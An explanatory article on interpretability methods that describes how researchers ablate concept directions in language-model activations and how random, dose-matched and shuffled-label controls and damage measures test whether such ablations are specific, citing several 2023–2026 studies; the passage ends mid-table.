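# Testing whether removing a concept from a language model's activations affects only that concept

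## What removing a direction does, and why a drop in performance proves little

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their standard tests is directional ablation, in which they delete the part of an activation that seems to represent a concept while the model runs, then observe what the model can no longer do. If the model stops answering questions about dogs after researchers delete "dog", that alone doesn't show that the deleted part represented only dogs. The deletion may also have removed concepts of other animals or damaged the model in general, and researchers need further experiments to tell these cases apart.

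### Concepts as directions

These language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. At each token position, the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the current token. By the last layer, it holds enough information to predict the next token. The model makes this prediction by using a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to turn the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

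The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and a concept need not line up with any one of them. The working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a unit vector d, called a concept direction, and that the dot product h·d measures how strongly the activation h represents the concept.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave the small model GPT-2 movie reviews built around a positive adjective ("incredible") or a negative one ("horrible"). They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and subtracted the negative mean from the positive mean. Four other methods gave similar directions. One of these used the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two groups apart, which had a cosine similarity of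 0.99 with the difference of means (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). For concepts without an opposite, Gurnee and colleagues took the activation after "Tell me about" plus the concept's name and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts.

The J-lens vector, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, starts from what the model might say. Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later one. For tiny nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over source positions t, over present and later positions t′, and over a thousand prompts:

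J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t and L the last layer.

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J(ℓ) gives one vector, the J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. A small change to the activations at layer ℓ raises the score of "dog" at the current or a later position most, on average over contexts, when it is in the direction of the J-lens vector for "dog". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives this property from the averaging. The vector can serve as d once it is divided by its length.

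J-lens vectors have limits as targets for ablation. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas ablation removes a whole component, which may be large. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an averaged Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, so the average may not describe any actual context well. They also show that averaging favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later tokens and consistent across contexts. In the basic method, a concept that takes two tokens to write, such as "prompt injection", has no J-lens vector of its own.

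### The ablation formula

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along d:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1, 5) and the direction to remove is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product of h and d is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so the component of h along d is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5). The reading along d is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and everything perpendicular to d, including the third coordinate, is unchanged. But the reading for a second concept with the direction (1, 0, 0) falls from 2 to 0.8, because that direction overlaps with d. Such overlap is one way that removing "dog" can weaken "cat".

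The formula doesn't specify where to apply it. After ablation at one layer, the next layer receives nothing along d, but later layers can write the concept back, using related information or copies at other token positions. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a clear case of this in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its activations through the same 48 layers four times. Removing a concept's J-lens vector during the second pass alone changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing it in the second, third and fourth passes left 71% of them correct. The second pass still affected the answers, since removing ten directions there instead of one left only 6 of the 42 correct.

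Ablation at every layer blocks this kind of repair along d. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied the formula at every layer, using a direction fitted to a divergent pattern of responses. This removed most of the behaviour, but 9 cases remained in one half of the data and 5 in the other. Ablating J-lens vectors across layers requires a different d at each layer, because the averaged Jacobian varies between them.

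The choice of token positions raises the same issue. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction at all positions, a model classifying movie reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. When they ablated it only at commas, the model lost 36%. Some of the sentiment information was stored at punctuation, and an experimenter who edited only emotional words like "horrible" would have missed it.

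Ablating a concept across more layers makes it less likely that the concept remains somewhere in the model, but it also disturbs more of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over bands of layers of different widths. Ablating the widest band brought accuracy on two-step factual questions close to zero. In separate tests of open-ended writing, removing more vectors or moving to later layers tended to make responses incoherent. So if ablation at one layer changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. If performance collapses after ablation at every layer, that is also weak evidence that losing the concept caused the collapse.

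### Steering, swapping and injection

Much of the evidence about concept directions comes from edits other than ablation, which test different things. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, giving h + αd, whereas ablation subtracts whatever component the activation has along d. For the vector above, steering with α = −2 gives the same result as ablation. But if an activation had no component along d, the same steering would give it a component of −2, while ablation would leave it unchanged.

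Swapping exchanges the readings along two concept directions. If a second concept has the direction (0, 0, 1), the example activation's readings are 2 on the first concept and 5 on the second. After the swap they are 5 and 2, and the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4, 2). When the directions are not perpendicular, Gurnee and colleagues solve for the two coordinates jointly so that the rest of the activation does not change. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

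Injection uses the same arithmetic as steering with a positive α, but its purpose is to test whether the model can report an added concept that the text doesn't suggest. Gurnee and colleagues injected "lightning" while the model read a user's message, and the model later named lightning as the thought it had detected.

Steering and injection test whether a direction is sufficient to produce an effect, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. A successful swap shows more specifically that the model takes the content of its answer from that direction. Damage is a less likely explanation for this result, since a damaged model would seldom give the correct number of legs for the animal swapped in. Success with one kind of edit does not guarantee success with another. In Huginn, another looped model that Wang and Reid studied, swapping a concept the model was about to name put the new concept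 among its top five outputs in 124 of 126 trials, but none of 97 injected concepts reached the top 100.

### Why a direction can classify or steer without being needed

A linear classifier succeeds if anything in the activation varies with the concept, even if later layers don't use that variation. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear classifiers could read task variables from a small model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing the classifiers' directions changed the model's behaviour about as little as removing the same number of random directions. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, classifiers recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer activations, but replacing those activations flipped the answer. It also reports that the count was easy to read in the final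 layer, where replacing activations did not change the answer.

Successful steering along a direction is weaker evidence that the model needs that direction than it looks, because a stronger push can make up for a poor match. Suppose the model uses a direction r, and the researcher has found a direction e whose cosine similarity with r is 0.5. Pushing along e moves the activation half as far along r as pushing along r itself, so doubling the push makes up the difference. Ablation has no strength to increase in this way. If the activation is c times r, removing its component along e leaves 0.75c along r, so three quarters of the concept remains. The fraction removed is the square of the cosine, so even a similarity of 0.9 leaves 19% behind.

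*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023) tested several candidate directions for how pleasant a situation is in Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from Meta. One was the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". This direction picked the more pleasant of two sentences about 78% of the time and could be used to steer the model. But removing it from the activations did not make a newly trained linear classifier any less accurate at predicting pleasantness. Removing the difference between class means was much more effective at lowering the classifier's accuracy. The test measured what a classifier could still find, so it is evidence about how completely the concept was removed, and only indirectly about what the model needed.

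A model may also need a direction for only some of its outputs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a direction that classifies statements as true or false flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper also tested removing small sets of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. Removing the sixteen features most closely aligned with the truth direction flipped behaviour on 6.8% of statements, compared with 12.1% for sixteen features chosen for both alignment and influence on the output, and 0.7% for random features. Alignment with the direction was therefore not enough to identify the features that most affected the model's behaviour.

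Whether a model needs a direction also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, and the language's name was readable through its J-lens vector at similar rates in four kinds of task. They then swapped that language's vector for another's. The model's answers matched the new language almost every time when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it. But the swap did not stop the model from continuing the passage in fluent Spanish or detecting an inserted French sentence. An experimenter who tested only continuation would have concluded that the direction had no effect.

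### Four explanations of a drop

Suppose that after we ablate a "dog" direction, the model no longer completes "The young of the animal that barks is a" with "puppy". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which studies attention heads (the components that move information between token positions), warns that showing a component is necessary does not identify what information it carries or why the model needs it. The same holds for directions. The ablation may have removed the concept "dog", or it may have removed something that dogs share with cats and horses, which would affect the whole category. It may have disrupted the model generally, with this question failing before easier ones because it takes two steps of inference. Or it may only have stopped the model from saying a particular word, leaving its knowledge of dogs intact.

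For the puppy question, the first three explanations predict the same failure. They come apart only when the experimenter asks other questions. In their pure forms they predict the following:

| Explanation | Animal that barks, its young (puppy) | Animal that purrs, its young (kitten) | Capital of France (Paris) | Animal that barks (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept removed | fails | survives | survives | fails |
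| Category removed | fails | fails | survives | fails |
| General disruption | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Word suppressed | survives | survives | survives | fails |

Real results are a matter of degree, and several explanations can hold at once, so "specific" has to be defined against each alternative. General disruption is ruled out only if the model keeps abilities unrelated to dogs, including ones as demanding as the puppy question, and an equally large edit along another direction doesn't cause the same drop. Ablation can disrupt the model even when d is well chosen, because zero may be an abnormal value. If activations on ordinary text have a component of 3 along d, ablation moves every activation outside its usual range. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, ablating J-lens vectors made responses to questions about experience incoherent before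 it changed their character in any other way.

We can rule out removal of the category only if the model still answers questions about cats and horses that were about as hard for it as the dog questions before the ablation. Questions about Paris don't help, because the model would still answer them even if the category had been removed. We can rule out word suppression only if performance also drops on questions whose right answer is a word other than "dog". Word suppression is a particular concern with J-lens vectors because they are defined by the model's tendency to say a word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore did not ablate the vectors for the unedited model's ten most likely output tokens. Removal of the concept is the best explanation only if all these conditions hold and the drop recurs across several different questions about dogs.

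Wang and Reid tested ablation on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Removing the J-lens vector of the concept a prompt was about left 72% of previously correct answers correct, while removing an unrelated word's vector left 100%. This control rules out the possibility that removing any direction would cause the same harm. It doesn't show whether neighbouring concepts were affected, because the control word was unrelated to the concept. It also doesn't rule out general disruption, since the unrelated word's direction may be almost absent from the activation, in which case removing it would change the activation very little.

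## Random and dose-matched directions as controls

A control ablation is more useful the more closely it matches the real one in everything except the concept removed. Wang and Reid removed the direction for an unrelated word, which repeats the procedure but may barely change the activation. Dose matching addresses this by making the control intervention as large as the real one, measured either by how much of the activation it removes or by how much disruption it causes. Researchers have used controls that vary in how much they hold constant, and those that hold more constant rule out more alternative explanations.

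### A random unit vector

The weakest control replaces the concept direction with a random one. The experimenter draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and divides the vector by its length, which makes all directions equally likely. The formula, layers and token positions stay the same, but the amount removed changes.

For the calculations that follow, let d be the number of dimensions in the residual stream, h an activation and r a random unit vector. Ablating r removes (h·r)r, which has squared length (h·r)². As a share of the squared length of h, that is the squared cosine of the angle between h and r. Now choose axes so that the first one points along h. The squared cosine is then the square of r's first coordinate. The squares of r's d coordinates add up to 1, and since r is equally likely to point anywhere, they all have the same average. That average must be 1/d:

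E[(h·r)²] / |h|² = 1/d

In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, ablating a random direction removes on average 0.024% of the activation's squared length. Ablating a concept direction that carries 1% of the squared length removes about 41 times as much. The concept ablation moves the activation by 10% of its length, while the random one typically moves it by less than 2%.

Removing any direction along which activations tend to be large will therefore have more effect than removing a random one, whether the direction represents "dog", animals in general or the position of a word in the sentence. Drawing more random directions doesn't help much, because they all remove similarly small amounts. The cosine between h and r has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 here, so a random direction that removed 1% of h's squared length would be more than six standard deviations from the mean.

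Researchers, including Gurnee and colleagues in their work on J-lens vectors, still use this control widely. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a direction that affects whether a model declines to answer. In the model Qwen3-4B, random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with that direction, and increasing the strength of interventions along them did not systematically change abstention. This comparison used a single generation run.

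An experimenter can check whether ablating a random direction changed the model's output. In the two 50-item runs of *From Behavior to Mechanism*, 21 and 23 completions showed the divergent pattern without any edit, and 19 and 23 showed it after ablation of a random direction. The random ablation nonetheless changed the text of 42 and 44 completions. It may still have been a much smaller edit than the real ablation, which changed every completion. Each token a language model generates depends on the tokens before it, so one altered token can change everything after it. The number of altered completions therefore doesn't show whether an edit was slight or large.

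### Why a ratio of 2,552 is not an effect size

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ran the random-direction control on 29 models and 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency. For each concept, Henry took about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the concept direction. Henry then measured how well the two groups remained separated at the model's final layer by dividing the distance between their means by the spread within the groups.

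Across 472 combinations of concept and model, ablating the concept direction reduced this separation by 66.3% on average. Henry also ablated ten random directions for each combination, which reduced the separation by 0.07% on average. The median ratio of the first reduction to the second was about 2,552.

Henry doesn't treat the ratio as an effect size, because it depends on the width of the model. In a model with d dimensions, the random reduction is roughly 1/d, so the ratio is roughly the concept reduction multiplied by d. A 66.3% reduction gives a ratio of about 679 in a model with 1,024 dimensions and 2,716 in one with 4,096, although the ablation worked equally well in both. In Henry's data, doubling the width did roughly double the ratio. Google's Gemma models had the highest ratio in a pilot with seven concepts, which Henry took as a sign that they encode concepts more precisely.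 They had the lowest ratio in the larger experiment, and Henry now rejects using either result to judge how precisely they encode concepts.

The share of pairs in which the concept direction beat all ten random directions is a better summary, since it doesn't grow with width. The concept direction did so in all 472 pairs, but Henry had started with 493 and excluded 21 in which ablating it failed to reduce separation. Most of those were in two GPT-2 models in which ablation often increased separation. The concept direction did worst in the excluded pairs, so the perfect score partly reflects the selection. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 96%, and the mean reduction in separation over all 493 pairs is at most 63.5%.

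Ten random directions are also too few to give strong evidence about any single pair. If the concept direction were another random draw, it would rank first among the eleven directions one time in eleven, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.09. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random directions.

The outcome measure is also biased towards the concept direction. Henry defined the direction as the difference between two group means and then measured the distance between group means, so ablating the direction almost automatically reduces that distance unless later layers rebuild the difference. Henry had not yet run the planned test of whether the models' behaviour changed.

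A random direction also doesn't test the choice of layer. In 341 of 493 pairs, Henry's preferred layers gave a larger reduction than the layers where separation peaks, but they were also deeper in the network, so fewer layers remained that could rebuild the concept. Compared with other layers at a similar depth, they gave a larger reduction in 263 pairs (53%), about what chance would produce.

### Matching how much the edit removes

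The simplest way to make a random ablation larger is to remove more directions. Removing k perpendicular random directions removes k/d of an activation's squared length on average, where d is the number of dimensions. If d is 4,096 and the concept direction carries 1% of the squared length, removing about 41 random directions matches the size of the concept ablation. The random ablation still spreads this loss over 41 directions, while the concept ablation removes it all from one.

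An alternative is to remove other components present in the same activation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoder features in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, involves the same features that support its answer when it responds directly. For each question, they found the features active in both cases, subtracted the features' combined contribution from the activation behind the direct answer, and measured how far the probability of that answer fell.

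The norm-matched control subtracts a vector built from features that were active only in the direct answer, added in random order until the vector was about as long as the real one. Because these features were active, the control removes something the activation actually contains.

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their controls as close to zero, but relative to the effect of removing the shared features, they were much larger in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, on science questions from ARC-Easy, removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer by 0.97, and removing norm-matched sets lowered it by 0.139. In Llama-3.1-8B, on science questions from OpenbookQA, the figures were 0.32 and 0.140. More than 40% of the apparent effect in the Llama model could therefore come from removing any active features with a matching norm.

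The true share could be even higher, because the Llama model had few features available for a control. When it answered an OpenbookQA question directly, an average of 18.3 features were active, and 12.7 of those were shared, leaving 5.6 for the control. Five or six features can usually match the combined length of thirteen only if they are unusually strong. When they fell short, the control edit was smaller than the edit it was supposed to match.

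For comparison with removing the shared features, Wang and colleagues also removed an equal number of the most strongly active features, shared or not. This had a slightly larger effect. The two sets probably overlap, so it is unclear how much the shared features matter because they are shared and how much because they are strongly active.

When a model writes a long response, the dose also depends on how often the edit changes the activations. If a feature is active on only one token in a thousand, setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 999. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) therefore matched their control features for frequency as well as strength.

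When researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic, such as body positions during a question about probability, it broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The researchers identified 26 features that might be involved by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the rate of successful self-correction to 2.8%.

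For the control, McKenzie and colleagues drew three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often as the original ones and about as strongly when active. They reused the same prompts and random seeds. Ablating these sets gave a rate of 4.2%, which did not differ significantly from 3.8%. Removing random features of similar activity did not reproduce the reduction, although three sets are too few to show how much the effect varies between sets.

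The match also had a weakness, because McKenzie and colleagues measured the features' activity on responses without steering but ran the ablations with steering. In responses where the model corrected itself, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses without self-correction. Unless the random features became similarly more active, the real ablation removed more than the control did during that part.

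Even a perfectly matched control would not have shown what the 26 features represent. Features that detect an off-topic answer would be expected to be more active when question and answer don't belong together, but about half of the 26 showed little difference or the opposite pattern. On 20 new prompts, ablating either kind of feature alone reduced self-correction by a similar amount. The control supports the claim that this set of features contributes to self-correction, but doesn't establish the set's function. Removing the direction of a rival concept would be a stricter control, since it would also hold the kind of content constant.

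### Directions from shuffled labels

A direction computed from examples can pick up accidental features of those examples, such as their topic or phrasing, and matching the size of the edit doesn't test for this. Label shuffling does so by repeating the whole computation with labels that no longer track the concept. When the examples come in pairs, the researcher reverses the sign of each pair's activation difference with probability one half, then averages the results. The texts, model and method stay the same, and only the consistent link between label and concept should disappear.

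Randomly swapping the two members of some pairs often doesn't remove the concept from the resulting direction. Suppose the concept changes every pair in the same way, so that all the differences are the same vector. Reversing some of them shortens their average but leaves it on the same line, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the concept direction again or its exact opposite.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much of the original direction remains after shuffling. They tested a steering direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users who are wrong). Of 320 shuffled directions, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The standard deviation of the cosine was 0.577 for shuffled directions and 0.014 for random ones. For shuffled directions, it was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer that they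 checked.

They also derived an approximate formula for this spread. Let δᵢ be the difference within pair i and u the direction of the average difference. Then

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ rms(δᵢ·u) / rms(|δᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The right-hand side measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the shared direction. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't make the shuffled directions less like the original. For the sycophancy direction the formula gives 0.606, close to the measured 0.577.

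Luo and colleagues were steering, where a direction and its reverse have opposite effects. In ablation, the formula h − (h·u)u gives the same result for u and −u, so shuffled directions that point backwards also remove the concept. The average squared cosine in this case is about 0.577², or one third, so ablating a shuffled direction would remove on average a third of what lies along the original. Because some shuffled versions are close copies of the original, clearly outperforming them is a demanding test of a concept direction, and failing to do so is only weak evidence against it.

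### Matching the disruption an edit causes

Two edits of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A stricter form of dose matching equalises the change in the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p that the unedited model gives to possible next tokens with the probabilities q that it gives after the edit:

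KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the edit changes nothing. Luo and colleagues measure it on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under test, so that matching edits by divergence doesn't cancel the effect they want to measure. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector v, the average divergence is approximately ½c²·vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. If vᵀFv is 1 for one direction and 4 for another, a push of the same strength causes four times as much divergence along the second, so halving the strength of the second push makes the divergences equal.

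Luo and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for every direction until its off-target divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. Steering along the anti-sycophancy direction then raised their test score, a difference between the model's scores for two answers, by 4.23. None of 320 random directions raised it as much, but their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the anti-sycophancy direction's effect. Random directions point towards the concept direction as often as away from it, so an effect proportional to their overlap with it would average out to zero. The 26.5% is therefore more likely to come from disruption itself. An experimenter who compared the anti-sycophancy direction only with the unedited model would have attributed this portion to the concept too.

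Luo and colleagues also drew 320 random directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most. This addresses the objection that an ordinary random direction lies where the model has almost no activity. None of these directions had a larger effect than the original either, though the top 5% came close, with effects above 3.84. Four of the 320 shuffled directions did have a larger effect, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with the original.

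Partially aligned directions, with a cosine of about 0.3, produced 73% of the effect on average. So a concept direction can have a larger effect than every random direction even if other directions would work as well or better. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared three of these controls across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. It also used steering, not ablation. Raj first chose layers and strengths that moved each behaviour while limiting the loss on general knowledge and reasoning tests, which gave 109 settings, and then tried 20 directions of each control type at each setting. To match KL divergence, Raj used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a random direction once its divergence was within 10% of the real direction's.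 This matching succeeded for 94.7% of directions.

The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The table pools Raj's results for the four models. Its last column gives the share of settings where the real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

| Control | What it holds constant | Average gain | Real direction above 97.5th percentile |
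|---|---|---|---|
| Random, norm-matched | Length of the added vector | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, KL-matched | Disruption on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | Examples, method and length | 0.001 | 72% |

All three averages are close to zero, but the real direction stood out much less often against shuffled labels than against ordinary random directions. The explanation could be that the shuffled-label directions are partial copies of the concept direction. Some would push with the concept and others against it, so their effects would cancel in the average but vary widely, which would raise the 97.5th percentile. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real direction exceeded that percentile at only 53% of settings. Each control has only 20 directions, so the percentile is a rough estimate, and Raj treats these shares as descriptive.

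The near-zero average for KL-matched directions seems to conflict with the 26.5% that Luo and colleagues found. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. If disruption alone made a model more sycophantic, that increase would count as a gain when steering towards sycophancy and a loss when steering away, so it would mostly cancel out in the average.

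KL matching is harder to apply to ablation, which removes only what the activation contains. Removing "dog" may change almost nothing on prompts unrelated to dogs, so a control matched on those prompts would also do almost nothing. Matching on prompts about dogs avoids this, but the divergence then includes the loss of the concept itself, and the control has to do enough unrelated damage to produce the same divergence. An experimenter could report both versions. Ablation also has no adjustable strength, so the control would have to subtract a random vector of variable length or remove a varying number of random directions.

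### Ablating a direction that failed validation

The controls so far use directions with no intended meaning, or features chosen without regard to the concept. A closer comparison is a direction computed for the same concept by the same method that turned out to represent it poorly. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used one in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, a study of why models abandon correct answers. They asked a model a trivia question, had the user object to its answer, and recorded whether it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

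For each of eight models, the researchers compared activations from conversations in which the model switched its answer with activations from conversations about the same question in which it held firm. They used the average difference as a "capitulation" direction and tested it on questions left out of the calculation. The direction passed if, at least 70% of the time, it gave a higher score to a conversation with a switch than to one without, and if it did clearly better than directions computed from shuffled labels. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction beat the shuffled ones but reached only 63%, so it failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 78% and passed.

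Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the directions at every layer. Ablation also affects the model's first answer, before the user objects. If it made the model miss the harder questions, the remaining correct answers would be on easier ones, which the model might defend better, so it would appear to switch answers less often. They therefore compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without ablation. This comparison leaves out damage to the first answers, so the number of questions lost at this step is worth reporting separately.

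They also generated both sets of conversations with the same software, because the two programs they used to run models gave different responses often enough to distort a small effect. They ran everything at full numerical precision because lower precision alone changed about one outcome in ten. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole questions 2,000 times and recalculated the change each time. Each question appears in several conversations, and if the model's answer to a question is uncertain, that question is likely to produce several switches. Treating those conversations as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

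| Model | Validation score | Questions | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (pass) | 150 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (pass) | 177 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 97 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation reduced switching from 17.8% to 13.0%. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B is another that classified well without being necessary. It passed validation, but ablating it had no detectable effect, and the interval excludes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

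Aamir and Bin Adil conclude from the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that the intervention doesn't reduce switching simply by disturbing models. The data support this only weakly. The interval for the failed direction includes reductions of up to 5.9 points, more than the 4.8 found for the valid one. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error of the difference. They also come from different models, and a larger model may respond differently to any ablation. Ablating a poorly validated direction in Qwen2.5-7B, such as one fitted at a layer where the classification was weak, would have held the model constant.

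## Measuring damage to unrelated abilities

Experimenters also look for off-target damage, meaning any harm the edit does to abilities that don't depend on the concept. Tests with control directions don't reveal this damage, because they only show whether a different edit would have had the same effect on the target concept.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of interpretability methods, defines an ablation as successful if it causes the impairment expected from losing the concept and changes no other behaviour. A model without "dog", for example, should write inaccurate captions for pictures of dogs. Testing for the impairment is easy, but confirming that nothing else changed would require testing every input the model could receive. Experimenters can only test a sample, so their result depends on which texts and tasks they choose and how they summarise the scores.

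### Common measures and what they miss

Many tests run the intact and ablated models on text unrelated to the concept and measure the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. This divergence rises with any change in the predictions, including harmless ones such as a shift of probability from "big" to "large". The calculation doesn't use the token that actually comes next, so it can't show whether the predictions got worse.

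Perplexity does use the actual next token. If q(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity is worse. An ablation can leave perplexity unchanged by improving some predictions and worsening others.

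Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which the intact and ablated models rank the same token first. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and ablation changes these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The top token has changed, but the KL divergence is only 0.005. If ablation instead changes 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the models still agree on the top token, but the divergence is 0.55, about a hundred times as large.

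Task batteries directly test several abilities, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. They show which of the tested abilities got worse, but not whether others did. Some tests can also miss damage to the abilities they cover. Guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options, so once a model is guessing, further damage barely lowers its score. On an easy test, a model can give the correct answers much lower probability and still get them all right.

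For open-ended writing, researchers often use another language model to grade coherence or quality. The grader can catch repetition and rambling that develop over many sentences, but it may give fluent text a high coherence score even if the text contains false statements.

### How an average hides a large loss

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a 1,000-token passage, and predicting ten of the tokens requires an inference that the text doesn't spell out. Ablation lowers the probability of the correct token at those ten positions from 0.8 to 0.001 and leaves the other 990 predictions unchanged. The average log probability falls by 10 × ln(800) / 1,000, or 0.067, so perplexity rises only to 10.7, and top-token agreement with the intact model is still 99%.

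The model can no longer make these inferences, but an ablation that lowered the probability of every correct token by 6.5% would give the same perplexity. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to report the loss at the worst positions as well as the mean loss, or average the loss separately over different kinds of token.

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of Qwen3-8B and found that the average score hid a failure on some tokens. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always giving the mean activation. A standard autoencoder and two versions of their new design all scored about 0.77 overall. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, the new versions scored 0.33 and 0.25, while the standard one scored −184.

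Part of this gap arises because activations vary less within that quarter than across all tokens, so the same error counts for more in the score. But the errors were also large in absolute terms, since the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations they should have matched. An average over tokens can similarly hide the damage from an ablation.

### Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors

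*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies several of these measures to the broad ablation mentioned earlier, which removes the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position. Gurnee and colleagues tested light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers, and compared them with a control that removed random directions from the same layers as the medium version.

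The intact Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the two-step factual questions easily, but heavy ablation brought its accuracy on them close to zero. Ablation changed next-token predictions much less at most positions in documents resembling the model's training text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that ablation disrupts particular kinds of processing and leaves most ordinary prediction intact.

The comparison between ordinary text and the two-step questions is uneven because much of ordinary text is easy to predict from the last few words. If a model could no longer make complex inferences, its predictions would still match the intact model's at most positions. A fairer test would use positions in ordinary text where the intact model was about as uncertain as it was on the two-step questions.

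The predictions that did change offer some support for the researchers' conclusion. In the researchers' examples, the intact model had inferred something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model remained fluent, but its continuations were more generic. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the kind of loss but not how common it is.

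Gurnee and colleagues scored the ablated Sonnet 4.5 relative to the intact model on a broader battery of fourteen tests. They included the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without ablation, for reference.

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tests |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) |
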